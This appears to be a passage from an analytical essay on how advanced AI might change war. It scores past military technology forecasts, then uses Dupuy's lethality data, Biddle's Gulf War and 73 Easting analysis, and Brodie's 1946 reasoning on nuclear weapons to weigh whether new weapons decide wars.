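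O'Hanlon's forecasts showed some skill. He rated two of the 29 areas revolutionary, and both were. Someone picking two at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of doing the same. But one of the two, computers, was the easiest choice on the list, since Moore's law had already held for 35 years. His "high" rating was much less useful. One of the eight areas he rated high ended above moderate, and so did two of the 19 he rated moderate, which is nearly the same proportion.

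Three of the 29 areas on his list, or about 10 per cent, saw revolutionary change. All three (hardware, software and robotics) are computing or depend heavily on it, so AI belongs with them. That makes 10 per cent much too low a starting point for judging how fast AI will improve as a tool, though a defender of the continuity argument might use it.

### Why he missed robotics and cyber vulnerability

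O'Hanlon had judged technologies one at a time, but drones improved because several technologies were combined. Computers and other components became small and cheap enough to go into many kinds of machine. The wars that followed the attacks of September 2001 then gave the American armed forces urgent reasons to use drones. They were hunting for al-Qaeda members, and drones were more expendable and less politically visible than manned aircraft. O'Hanlon could not have predicted this demand from the engineering literature of the late 1990s.

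He also missed cyber vulnerability, which wasn't on his list at all. He correctly forecast that computers would advance at a revolutionary pace, but not how exposed armed forces would become by putting them into everything. People in the 1990s knew that computers were vulnerable but tended to treat this as a temporary problem, like the Y2K bug. He now thinks cyber vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the whole period. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that virtually no major American weapon had cyber systems that anyone could confidently vouch for.

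A retired Army logistics general told O'Hanlon that the Army often had no idea where its supplies were in the 1991 Gulf War, but was much better at tracking them by the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The general said it might do much worse in a future war, because an enemy cyberattack could disable the computers it relies on. Better computers may therefore even have set armed forces back, though O'Hanlon noted that no war between near-equals had yet tested this.

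He concludes that forecasters can often predict progress in a single technology but find it much harder to predict how armed forces will combine several technologies and organise themselves to use them. His results therefore can't fully settle the RMA dispute, because an RMA also needs new concepts and organisations, which his method doesn't forecast.

### Did the technology exist?

Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Philip Perconti, its director, scored a wider set of forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took the forecasts from a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army study project, O'Hanlon's book, and *The War in 2020*, a 1991 novel by Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters.

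The scorers left out Krepinevich's 1992 assessment because it set no date. They also dropped statements too vague to check, such as "growing role of information", and statements about nuclear, chemical and biological warfare or anything purely naval or airborne. Where a forecaster had added a caveat, for instance that a weapon might arrive if research went well, they removed the caveat and scored the plain claim that the weapon would be available. This left 81 statements.

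Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four of them judging each statement. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it in tests or was using it, even experimentally, or if a company had put it on sale. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually took the prevailing view and gave more weight to those who knew the field best.

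The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information technologies (sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical technologies, such as guns, vehicles and armour, averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at targets the shooter can see scored lowest, at 0.50. Kott and Perconti calculate that a gap this large between information and physical technologies is unlikely to be due to chance.

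They also judged that 89 per cent of the statements pointed to promising lines of research, because there had been real advances and laboratories were still investing. This is a weak test, since a laboratory can fund a technology for decades without getting a usable weapon from it.

The forecasts were scored mainly on whether the technology came to exist, which is a much easier test to pass than whether it affected war. One 1996 forecast was that a commander would see every enemy platform on a screen and could click on an icon for drone footage. A system that did this on a test range would count as a success, even if commanders in real wars saw only a fraction of the enemy. Some forecasts were also easy. The think-tank report predicted in 1996 that cruise missiles would be stealthy, but the US Air Force had been receiving stealthy ones since the early 1990s.

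O'Hanlon thought he had been too optimistic about sensors, while Kott and Perconti found that nearly all the sensing forecasts had come true. The findings differ because Kott and Perconti counted whether particular devices existed, such as radars that see through walls and detectors that locate a sniper after the first shot, while O'Hanlon judged how much whole areas of sensor technology had improved. Kott and Perconti's list also left out sonar and germ detectors, two of the areas where progress had been disappointing or absent.

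Some of the 81 statements contradict one another. Peters and the magazine article expected aircraft to carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. An average of 0.76 would not have helped a planner in 2000 decide whom to believe.

O'Hanlon's misses were foreseeable. In his own book, he expected drones to carry laser designators and deliver weapons, yet he still underrated how far robotics would go. By 1996, Peters and the think-tank report had both predicted computer viruses that could break into distant machines and destroy them, but O'Hanlon's list did not include cyberattack.

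Kott and Perconti point out a more serious gap in their own study. They scored the predictions forecasters made but did not count technologies that arrived unpredicted, so a forecaster could do well on their test by sticking to safe predictions, like O'Hanlon's rival. They write that failing to forecast a technology is just as serious as forecasting one that never comes, since a country could face a catastrophic surprise.

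### Why one study found 76 per cent and another 14

Other researchers have scored civilian technology forecasts, with very different results. According to Kott and Perconti, R. E. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

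Fye and colleagues (2013) reported a far lower figure. Forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 per cent of the time, and those looking eleven or more years ahead only 14 per cent. But Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year.

Under Fye's rule, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 succeeds if the technology arrives between 2014 and 2026. If it arrives in 2010, Fye and colleagues count a failure, but Kott and Perconti count a success because it exists by 2020. If it arrives in 2024, the scores are reversed. Fye's window also grows with the length of the forecast, from three years in all for a five-year forecast to twelve for a twenty-year forecast. Long-range forecasters did worse despite having much wider windows.

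| Who scored | What they scored | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hanlon | 29 areas, from 2000 for 2020 | The area progressed as much as he had forecast | 66% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements, from 1991 to 2000, mostly for 2020 | The technology existed by 2020 | 76% on average |
| Albright | Forecasts from 1967 for 2000 | Judged correct by 2000 | About 80% for computers and communications, under about 50% elsewhere |
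| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts of 11 years or more | It happened near the forecast year | 14% |

These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting which technologies will exist in twenty or thirty years, especially in computing, but poor at predicting when each will arrive. Timing depends on budgets and wars as well as engineering. Kott and Perconti deliberately left the effect of budgets and wars out of their test because armed forces often delay fielding a new weapon until they need it.

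Much of the argument about AI mixes these questions together. A forecast that a particular military use of AI will exist by 2040 is the kind that has done well. Forecasts that name a specific year, such as 2029, have mostly failed, and they can be too late as well as too early. None of these four studies scored forecasts of how a technology would affect the outcome of a war.

### O'Hanlon's forecast for 2020 to 2040, six years in

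*Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, also published in 2018, applies O'Hanlon's method and three grades to the next twenty years. It keeps his 29 areas and adds ten, including AI, offensive cyber operations and quantum computing. This time he wrote that the RMA "may be back", and he expected computers, robotics and AI to change the character of warfare considerably more than it had changed in the previous two decades. He left open whether these changes would amount to a revolution, so no outcome could prove him wrong on that point, but the individual forecasts are easier to check.

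He was right about the direction of AI. He rated the odds of major breakthroughs as high, and they came early. But his examples were programs that learn to pick out missiles in photographs or people in crowds, as in the Pentagon project that became Maven. Four years later, in *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, O'Hanlon (2022) described AI in almost the same words, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent prose, in 2020. Neither paper mentions language models, which today's agents run on. He had made a similar mistake about computers in 2000, picking the right area but missing much of what would come out of it.

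He also thought that China or Russia might soon lead in AI. By late 2026 the strongest models were still American. The best openly available models were Chinese and some months behind, and Russia was not among the leaders.

In robotics, he expected large numbers of cheap drones, and swarms of small robots that would communicate with each other and attack where defences were weakest. Cheap drones soon appeared in large numbers in the war in Ukraine. Swarms have been slower to come, since a human pilot has steered each small attack drone for most of that war.

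The forecast date for a robot that decides for itself when to shoot has already slipped. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the United States could be about a decade from being able to build one, though it had no plans to. In 2022 O'Hanlon judged that it was probably "still close to a decade away". Years earlier, the LOCAAS weapon, which the Air Force dropped, could apparently attack a missile launcher unaided. Deciding which person to kill is much harder than recognising a launcher, so LOCAAS was not the robot Selva had in mind. But part of the delay was a choice, and O'Hanlon's method cannot forecast when armed forces will change their minds.

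His record on physical technologies is mixed so far. In 2018 he thought electromagnetic rail guns might soon replace ordinary guns on some large ships, but the US Navy shelved its rail gun in 2021. He was cautious about reusable rockets because earlier promises of cheap launches had not been kept, but SpaceX now reuses its boosters routinely. By 2022 he had narrowed his forecast, writing that digital technology would drive any military revolution before 2040, while vehicles, ships and aircraft would change much more slowly.

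AI probably already meets his definition of the top grade, at least as a tool. In 2020 no headquarters had a program that could answer an officer's questions in plain language from the organisation's own files and help draft a plan. A forecaster who rated all 39 areas "moderate" in 2018 may well turn out to be right about armour, fuels and ships, but is already wrong about AI.

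## Why do deadlier weapons so seldom decide wars?

The two 2018 studies scored whether weapons would exist and how much they would improve, but a weapon's effect on an army also depends on how the army behaves under fire. Soldiers standing in rows in a field are much easier to kill than soldiers scattered among ditches and cellars, and over the past two centuries armies have stopped standing in rows. The claim that opponents adapt rests mainly on this change, and historical figures give a rough idea of how much difference it makes.

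### Lethality times exposure

The simplest model has two terms:

losses = lethality × exposure

Lethality here means the number of people a weapon could hit in a given time if they made perfect targets. Exposure is the share of that number the weapon can still hit once they have spread out, taken cover and kept moving. If a weapon becomes a hundred times deadlier and exposure falls to a hundredth of what it was, losses stay the same. The effects of these precautions multiply, so no single one has to achieve the whole reduction. If an army spreads its soldiers ten times as thinly, keeps them out of sight four-fifths of the time, and stays far enough away to halve the enemy's hits, its exposure falls by a factor of 10 × 5 × 2, or 100.

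In 1964, the US Army commissioned a study of weapons since antiquity from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, directed by Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian. In *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), Dupuy gave each weapon a lethality index. He multiplied the number of shots or blows in an hour by the number of people each could hit, then adjusted for range, accuracy, reliability and the chance that a hit would put someone out of action. A sword scored 20, an eighteenth-century flintlock 47, the US Army's 1903 rifle 778, a First World War machine gun about 12,700 and a Second World War medium tank about 2.2 million.

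For each of four wars, Dupuy then added up the weapons of a typical force of 100,000 men and estimated how much ground it occupied. The areas in the table are converted from square miles.

| War | Lethality index of 100,000 men | Area they occupied | Men per square kilometre | Index per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 million | 21 km² | 4,800 | 0.26 million |
| American Civil War | 14.3 million | 27 km² | 3,700 | 0.54 million |
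| First World War | 233 million | 363 km² | 280 | 0.64 million |
| Second World War | 1,280 million | 4,470 km² | 22 | 0.29 million |

Between Napoleon's time and the Second World War, a force of a given size became about 230 times as lethal but spread over about 215 times as much ground, so its firepower per square kilometre was almost the same at the end as at the start. It was about twice as high in the American Civil War and the First World War, because weapons had improved faster than armies had spread out. Dupuy thought that in those wars tactics had not caught up with the weapons.

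The number of soldiers a shell hits depends on how far apart they are. The burst of a French 75-millimetre shell covered about 250 square metres. Dupuy calculated the gun's lethality index by assuming a packed crowd with four square feet for each man, so that one shell could hit 675 people. A shell landing at random on a Napoleonic army would have hit about one man. Against a force as spread out as those of the Second World War, it would have taken roughly 180 shells to hit one. Real shells hit more men than this because gunners aim and soldiers bunch together. But Dupuy's estimates for rifles show a similar pattern. He calculated that a Napoleonic musket caused 0.14 casualties per day of battle and a rifle in the heavy fighting of 1944 only 0.09, although the rifle's index was sixteen times as high.

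An army can spread out only so far, because its reserves have to reach a threatened position before it is lost. Dupuy calculated that reserves on foot needed about three hours to cross a Napoleonic army's ground and eight and a half to cross a corps's ground in the First World War. In the Second World War, trucks covered more than three times that distance in under four hours. Armies could spread out that far only because they had new machines other than weapons.

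### How rough the figures are

Dupuy warned that nobody had complete and accurate statistics on what individual weapons did in battle, even for the twentieth century. He chose one constant in his range formula "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". He estimated the areas of Napoleonic battlefields from maps and said the estimates gave only an order of magnitude. For the world wars, he took the areas from another officer's 1960 article. Tanks make up nearly half of the total for the Second World War, so a different guess about tanks would have changed that total a lot. The close match between 230 and 215 is partly luck, though both figures would probably still be above a hundred with different guesses.

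According to The Dupuy Institute's summary of his 1980 book, Dupuy later concluded that average daily casualty rates had fallen since 1600 while weapons grew deadlier. Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat*, checked this against 605 engagements and only partly agreed, finding that daily losses held level from the 1600s until the Napoleonic Wars and then fell steadily. He measured dispersion as soldiers per kilometre of front because he could find a unit's width in the records but not its depth. On that measure, the armies of the American Civil War were no more spread out than Napoleon's, yet they lost a smaller share of their men each day. From the First World War to the Second, soldiers per kilometre fell by a factor of only about one and a half, while daily losses fell much more.

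Lawrence concluded that he had to count two other precautions along with dispersal: fighting from longer range and making more use of cover and concealment. He also tried to fit a formula linking dispersal to casualties, but failed. A RAND Corporation analyst he asked had not noticed any such link either. The model describes two centuries of fighting well but cannot forecast the losses in a particular battle.

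It also leaves a large gap in the continuity argument. If both armies spread out and take cover, a deadlier weapon gives neither much of an advantage, but if only one does, the other may suffer a catastrophe.

### The modern system

Stephen Biddle, an American defence scholar, built a theory on that difference. In *Military Power* (2004) he argues that growing lethality has been the main technological change on the battlefield since at least 1900. By 1914 it was already suicidal for massed soldiers to move in the open. Later inventions have mainly increased the distance at which exposed soldiers can be killed.

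Armies found an answer to deadlier weapons, which Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers advance in small groups from one piece of cover to the next, while artillery and machine guns force the defenders to keep their heads down. Defenders hide, spread out in depth and hold back reserves for a counterattack. Both sides rely on combined arms. None of this requires the newest equipment, but it does require well-trained troops and junior leaders who can act without waiting for orders.

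According to the theory, better weapons do increasing harm to armies that fight badly but make much less difference when both armies fight well. Biddle had already used this view to challenge forecasts of revolutionary change in his 1998 article *The Past as Prologue*, and he later interpreted the war in Ukraine in much the same way.

He tested the theory on three battles, on statistics about twentieth-century wars and battles, and in computer simulations. Two of the battles are hard to explain if equipment and numbers decide the result. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British trench lines with hardly any tanks, though the weapons of that war supposedly favoured the defender. In July 1944, near Caen in Normandy, three British armoured divisions attacked behind a huge aerial bombardment and failed to break through a deep German defence. The third battle was the 1991 Gulf War, which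 looks at first like a victory for technology.

### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States assembled a coalition of 39 countries to drive it out. The Coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991. It soon crippled Iraq's air defences, and for more than a month its aircraft attacked targets across Iraq and Kuwait day and night. Meanwhile two army corps moved secretly westward, beyond the end of the main Iraqi line. Iraq had placed 26 divisions of conscript infantry at the border, nine mechanised divisions of better quality behind them, and eight divisions of the Republican Guard, its elite force, well to the rear.

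The ground attack began on 24 February. US Marines broke into the border defences near the coast while the two corps went round their western end. The conscripts offered little resistance and surrendered in large numbers. By 26 February the Coalition had reached Kuwait City, and the surviving Iraqi forces were trying to withdraw through Basra. Perhaps six Iraqi divisions, three of them from the Guard, took up positions to keep the road open. For 41 hours the US Army's VII Corps attacked them head-on, in the heaviest fighting of the war. The corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks, had 47 soldiers killed, and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

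The best-documented of these fights was at 73 Easting, a line on the map in nearly featureless desert. On the afternoon of 26 February, three troops of the 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, each with 20 to 30 armoured vehicles, came out of a sandstorm onto a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna Division. Captain H. R. McMaster led the first troop, with nine M1 tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles. He attacked at once, and in about 40 minutes his troop hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle the three troops had destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American. A second American vehicle was apparently hit by friendly fire.

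In the 1991 Gulf War, the Coalition lost 240 dead out of 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its lopsided victory of 1967, and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland or France. Even the best published forecast of Coalition losses was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Some writers on advanced AI now cite the result as an example of what a technological lead can do.

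### Why the Coalition lost so few

General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the Coalition, attributed its victory to its weapons, modern technology, training, good troops and support from the host nation. Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, objects that this leaves out the enemy. He thinks the Coalition won mainly because most Iraqis did not fight: "The Americans gave a war and no one showed up." The US Air Force historian Perry Jamieson, in *The Victor* (2015), writes that the air campaign devastated the Iraqi forces and prepared the battlefield for victory.

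*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) presents evidence against each of these explanations taken alone. Bombing had destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks in the theatre but less than 24 per cent of the Republican Guard's. About 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles remained, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of those tanks fought back. At 73 Easting, American crews heard small-arms fire hitting their vehicles. Some Iraqi infantry hid until the Americans had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind. After dark, the Tawakalna Division counterattacked in several waves.

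Tank technology could not explain the result by itself either. The Marines mostly had M60s, a 1960s design without the M1A1's heat-sensing sights or advanced armour, and they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s had fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident force that simulated T-72s, and the resident force almost always won.

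Better soldiers alone do not explain the Coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War either. Israel in 1967 and Britain in the Falklands in 1982 also had much better-trained troops than their opponents, but their loss rates were at least ten times as high as the Coalition's.

Biddle's own explanation combines skill with technology. The Iraqis made mistakes that armies had made for decades, and the new weapons made those mistakes far more costly. He gives several examples:

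- Western crews dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil. The Guard piled loose sand around its tanks on the surface. In a flat desert the piles were visible from thousands of metres away, and they stopped nothing. American crews saw their rounds pass through the sand, through the vehicle behind it and out the other side.
- The Guard had posted a few observers in front of its main position at 73 Easting. The Americans evidently destroyed these posts before they could send a message, and the local commander did not treat their silence as a warning.
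- The Iraqis laid hardly any mines and dug no ditches to slow an attack. Their artillery could not follow moving targets, or even concentrate on a fixed point as the Americans drove past it.

Air power made the lack of warning worse. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles and run to shelters when explosions began. At 73 Easting, many crews apparently mistook the first shots for another air raid, so the Americans were firing at empty tanks. Air power therefore played an important part in the ground victory, well beyond the tanks it destroyed.

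### Fighting 73 Easting again

After the war, the US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, reconstructed the battle minute by minute from surveys of the ground and interviews with the soldiers. Biddle refought it in Janus, an Army combat simulation, with one or more conditions changed. He corrected two Iraqi mistakes, the poor positions and the lack of warning. He also took away two American advantages, command of the air and the thermal sights, which detect heat through dust and darkness. In one run he let the American formation straggle, as a poorly trained unit's would. The three American troops had about 68 armoured vehicles.

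| Run | Iraqi mistakes | What the Americans lacked | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fought | Poor positions, no warning | Nothing | 2 |
| A | None | Nothing | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | Nothing | 5 |
| C | Poor positions | Nothing | About 2 |
| D | Poor positions | Thermal sights | 39 |
| E | Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights | 16 |
| F | Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights, command of the air | 40 |
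| G | Poor positions, no warning | A tight formation | More than 25 |

In run A the Americans kept all their technology and lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles, while Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Thermal sights did not work against well-dug positions, because a tank that stays below ground level and rises to fire only when its own crew sees a target gives an attacker nothing to aim at from long range. Both sides then opened fire at short range, where the Americans' range advantage of more than 1,600 metres no longer helped. Earth also gives a tank protection that loose sand does not.

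Runs B and C are more worrying for anyone who hopes that adaptation will blunt new weapons. Janus gives every crew American-level skill unless the user programs a mistake, so the Iraqis in these runs were nearly as good as the Americans. Their one mistake was taking poor positions, and they were wiped out while the Americans lost two to five vehicles. In run D, without thermal sights, the Americans lost 39 vehicles against the same poor positions. The more advanced the attacker's weapons, the fewer mistakes a defender can survive.

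Biddle concluded from this that technology was widening the gap in performance between skilled and unskilled armies. He thought future wars would have more varied results, so he did not expect Gulf-style victories to become the norm. He advised the Pentagon against cutting training to pay for newer weapons. He also thought the United States could well win again with very low losses against an enemy no more skilled than Iraq's army. It did so in 2003, when its forces reached Baghdad in three weeks.

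His other claim, that new weapons change little between armies of equal skill, is less well supported. None of the seven runs puts an American force with older equipment against an Iraqi defence that makes no mistakes. In such a run, the Americans might have lost about 50 vehicles again, which would mean the technology made almost no difference against a skilled enemy, or they might have lost all 68. The simulation shows that a skilled enemy can remove most of the benefit of thermal sights, but not how much benefit remains.

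### The critics of 1997

Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, summarizes and answers three replies published in the same journal as his original article. Daryl Press argued that either the Coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough on its own. Thomas Keaney implied that air technology had mattered most. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited "situation awareness", meaning better knowledge of where everyone was.

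Press relied on two battles. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment fought off an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which he took as evidence that skill was enough to win. He took Wadi al Batin, where American M1 tanks easily beat T-72s at close range, as evidence that technology was enough.

Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were defending, and that defenders had often repelled clumsy attacks with very few losses. Attacking prepared positions, as the Coalition did in most of its ground fighting, is much harder. He also pointed out that the Iraqis shot very badly at Wadi al Batin, where at least 76 stationary T-72s scored between four and eleven hits at point-blank range. They still destroyed four M1s with hits to the side or rear, where the armour is thinner. A skilled defender would have arranged his tanks to get many more such shots.

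In his reply to Press, Biddle also separates two questions. Press was explaining why the war was one-sided, and Biddle why Coalition losses were so much lower than in any comparable attack. Biddle accepts that skill alone gave Israel a one-sided victory in 1967. New weapons therefore explain the Coalition's low losses more convincingly than they explain its victory. Press's question matters at least as much for judging which weapons decide wars, and Biddle's evidence does not show that the Coalition needed its newest weapons to win.

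The surviving Guard tanks weaken Keaney's case, though the crews who stayed in their shelters support it somewhat. The awareness explanation overlaps with Biddle's, since the Iraqi failure to give warning was also a failure to know where the enemy was. The two explanations would lead to different predictions if a skilled army with poor sensors fought an unskilled one with excellent sensors, but the Gulf War was not such a contest.

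### What adaptation requires

Dispersal, cover and movement can offset a new weapon only if a defence against it is possible. A tank crew can find solid earth almost anywhere, but a city cannot disperse or dig in quickly, which is why nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Final Report on Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964) lists 18 major advances in weapons, from the Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb. It concludes that only the atomic bomb changed the balance of power simply by being invented and demonstrated, and that in the other cases the balance changed when someone found a new way to use a weapon.

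Armies also need time to learn. The historian Theodore Ropp thought that small units learn to counter new weapons faster than armies learn to exploit them. In the First World War, soldiers adjusted to machine guns and quick-firing artillery well before commanders learned how to attack with them. That favours the continuity argument, but those soldiers had years to adjust. The main battles of Iraq's Republican Guard in 1991 lasted 41 hours, and many of the crews at 73 Easting realized they were under ground attack only when their tanks were already burning.

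Even with time, some armies cannot adapt, or their leaders will not let them. Ropp gives the example of Frederick the Great, who saw the value of light infantry fighting in loose order but feared it would undermine the discipline his army depended on. In 1918 Germany neglected anti-tank weapons, partly because its leaders worried that preparing for tanks would damage morale. Iraq had recently fought Iran for eight years, yet its best divisions still could not do what any Western tank crew learned in training. Biddle suspected in 1996 that armies as unskilled as Iraq's were more common than some people assumed. If so, new weapons can still decide many wars, whenever a country that can use them well attacks one that cannot hide from them.

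### Where the theory is hard to test

Skill is much harder to measure than the range of a gun. Biddle acknowledged this, and complained that researchers had put enormous effort into studying weapons and very little into studying the people who used them. Without a measure taken before the war, researchers may be tempted to judge an army's skill by its results. A defeated army will always turn out to have made mistakes, so almost any result could then fit the theory. A fair test would grade armies in peacetime and then forecast their losses. The analysts of 1990 counted Iraq's tanks fairly well, but to forecast 240 deaths they would also have had to know how Iraqi crews dug those tanks in.

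The mistake-free Iraqi defence was only simulated, and Biddle concedes that simulation is not reality. The nearest real evidence comes from the training centre in the Mojave, where the resident force knows the ground and nobody dies. Both kinds of evidence support him, but neither reproduces a war in which a skilled army fights on for months with much worse equipment. He also limits his conclusions to the technology of 1991 and allows that later weapons might change how battles work.

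## Which technologies did break the pattern, and who foresaw it?

Nuclear weapons are the best candidate for a military technology that broke the pattern of adaptation. Some people understood this within months of Hiroshima, while others, often with more experience of war, thought the atomic bomb was a bigger version of what air forces already had. But only a few years earlier, the British government had been badly wrong in expecting ordinary bombers to devastate London within weeks. Most such warnings are wrong, but a forecaster who dismisses them all will miss the atomic bomb. It therefore matters whether people could have told the two cases apart using what they knew at the time.

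### The people who saw a bigger bomb

In October 1945 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, made the continuity argument when he said that people had so far been able to devise a counter-weapon or a defence for every weapon. President Truman told Congress much the same later that month.

Alexander de Seversky, an aircraft designer who had campaigned for air power during the war, toured Hiroshima and Nagasaki and concluded, in Time's summary, that "the atomic bomb is just another bomb". He blamed flimsy buildings for much of the destruction and thought that in an American city of steel and concrete the bomb would have done no more damage than ten tons of TNT. He had a point about the buildings, but his ten-ton figure was far too low. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT wrecks about 160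 times the area that a ten-ton bomb does. An Army newspaper reported on an interview that November in which he again said people had "greatly overemphasized" the bomb's power (Graham, 1945, *De Seversky Claims Power Of Bombs Overemphasized*).

P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1948, made a much better case. The Allies had dropped more than a million tons of ordinary bombs on Germany without breaking civilian morale or arms production. Blackett counted one atomic bomb as equal to about 2,000 tons of ordinary bombs, so Germany had in effect survived several hundred atomic bombs. *Russia and the Bomb*, a review of his 1948 book in The Spectator that year, explains that if atomic bombs were not "an altogether different order of weapon", they did not call for drastically new political arrangements either.

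American critics attacked Blackett's reading of the evidence. Torrey, who had helped write the official American survey of wartime bombing, complained in a 1949 letter to Physics Today that the survey supported quite different conclusions. He also pointed out that Blackett thought a decisive result against the Soviet Union would take thousands of atomic bombs, while the New York Times reporter William Laurence thought fifty would do. Scientific American's *A U. S. Physicist's Reply to Professor Blackett* (1949) argued that a sudden air attack on military objectives would be decisive. Yet Hessler, in *The A-Bomb Won't Do What You Think!*, used the bombing survey to argue against relying on the bomb.

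Blackett was right about the weapons of 1948. The United States then had about 50 atomic bombs. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned attack, with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and would not by itself bring surrender. But Blackett's argument depended on the number and power of the bombs, and both soon grew. By 1957 the United States had more than 5,000 nuclear weapons. The hydrogen bomb it tested in the Pacific in March 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. According to The Spectator (1956), Blackett by then thought global war very unlikely, because each side feared the other's retaliation.

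US President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, publicly treated small atomic weapons as ordinary equipment. *Time* once quoted him calling them "an almost routine part of our equipment". In March 1955, during a crisis with China over islands near Taiwan, his secretary of state said that the United States would probably use them in a general war in the Far East. *President Eisenhower's Rational For Using Nuclear Weapons* (2019) recounts that when a CBS reporter asked Eisenhower about this the next day, he replied that against strictly military targets he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". *Use of Atom Weapons*, a newspaper report from that April, includes Senator Mike Mansfield's response that trying to fight a limited atomic war might lead to national suicide. Eisenhower may have been trying to frighten China more than stating a theory,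 and he never used an atomic weapon.

The US Army planned as if he meant it. In 1953 it sent cannon to West Germany that could fire atomic shells. From 1956 it reorganised each infantry division into five self-contained battle groups, which were supposed to spread out to survive an atomic attack and gather quickly to exploit one. Armies had used the same dispersal against every deadlier weapon since Napoleon's time. The battle groups proved too weak for ordinary fighting, and the Army gave up the design in the early 1960s.

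Dispersal also would not have protected the people living on the battlefield. In June 1955, NATO air forces simulated more than 300 atomic strikes, mostly on West German territory, in an exercise called Carte Blanche. The strikes would have killed an estimated 1.7 million Germans and wounded 3.5 million within days.

### What Brodie saw in 1946

Bernard Brodie, a historian of naval technology at Yale, had worked out most of this by February 1946. He edited *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946). In its introduction, Frederick Dunn, the director of Yale's Institute of International Studies, wrote that to speak of the bomb as "just another weapon was highly misleading". Brodie based his case on why each of the ways people had coped with earlier weapons would fail against the bomb, rather than on how horrible it was.

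Brodie first disputed Nimitz's history. Between the wars the British thought they had found the answer to the submarine, but German submarines then sank more than 23 million tons of shipping. The defences that people had called answers only reduced the damage, which was good enough against earlier weapons. In the summer of 1944 Britain defended London against the V-1, a German flying bomb, with fighters, guns and balloons. On the best day, 28 August, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 bombs that approached England, and only four reached London. Brodie wrote that if those four had carried atomic explosives, Londoners would not have considered the record a good one.

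The atomic bomb also gave existing aircraft a much longer reach. An air force using ordinary bombs had to send the same aircraft out repeatedly, so it could not lose more than about a tenth of them on a raid, and each had to carry enough fuel to get home. An aircraft that could fly 6,000 miles nonstop therefore had a useful bombing range of less than 1,500 miles. But dropping one atomic bomb justified losing the aircraft and its crew, so the aircraft could fly one way and use nearly its full range.

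General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, thought only a country with air superiority could be sure of delivering atomic bombs, because they were so expensive that nearly every one had to reach its target. Brodie answered that the price would soon fall to about a million dollars, less than the cost of two of the bombers America had routinely lost over Germany. If destroying an enemy's industry took 500 bombs, a country with 5,000 could lose nine for each one that arrived and still do it. He thought a great power could build 5,000 in ten to fifteen years, and the United States did it in about twelve.

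The remaining difference was how quickly the destruction could happen. Ordinary bombs had also destroyed many cities, but *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), a chapter of the same book, argued that the essential change with atomic bombs was that they concentrated the violence into days. The United States had built most of its wartime forces after Pearl Harbor, but after an atomic attack a country would have to fight with the soldiers and weapons it already had. Nobody would have the years that armies had in the First World War to learn new tactics.

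Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation. A country that lost its cities a few hours or days after destroying its enemy's would have gained little. Retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack, as long as the attacker thought there was a good chance of it. So although the military had existed mainly to win wars, Brodie wrote, "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." To do that, a country needed bombs and aircraft or rockets that would survive an attack. The ability to retaliate is called a second-strike capability, and a later section discusses whether advanced AI could take it away.

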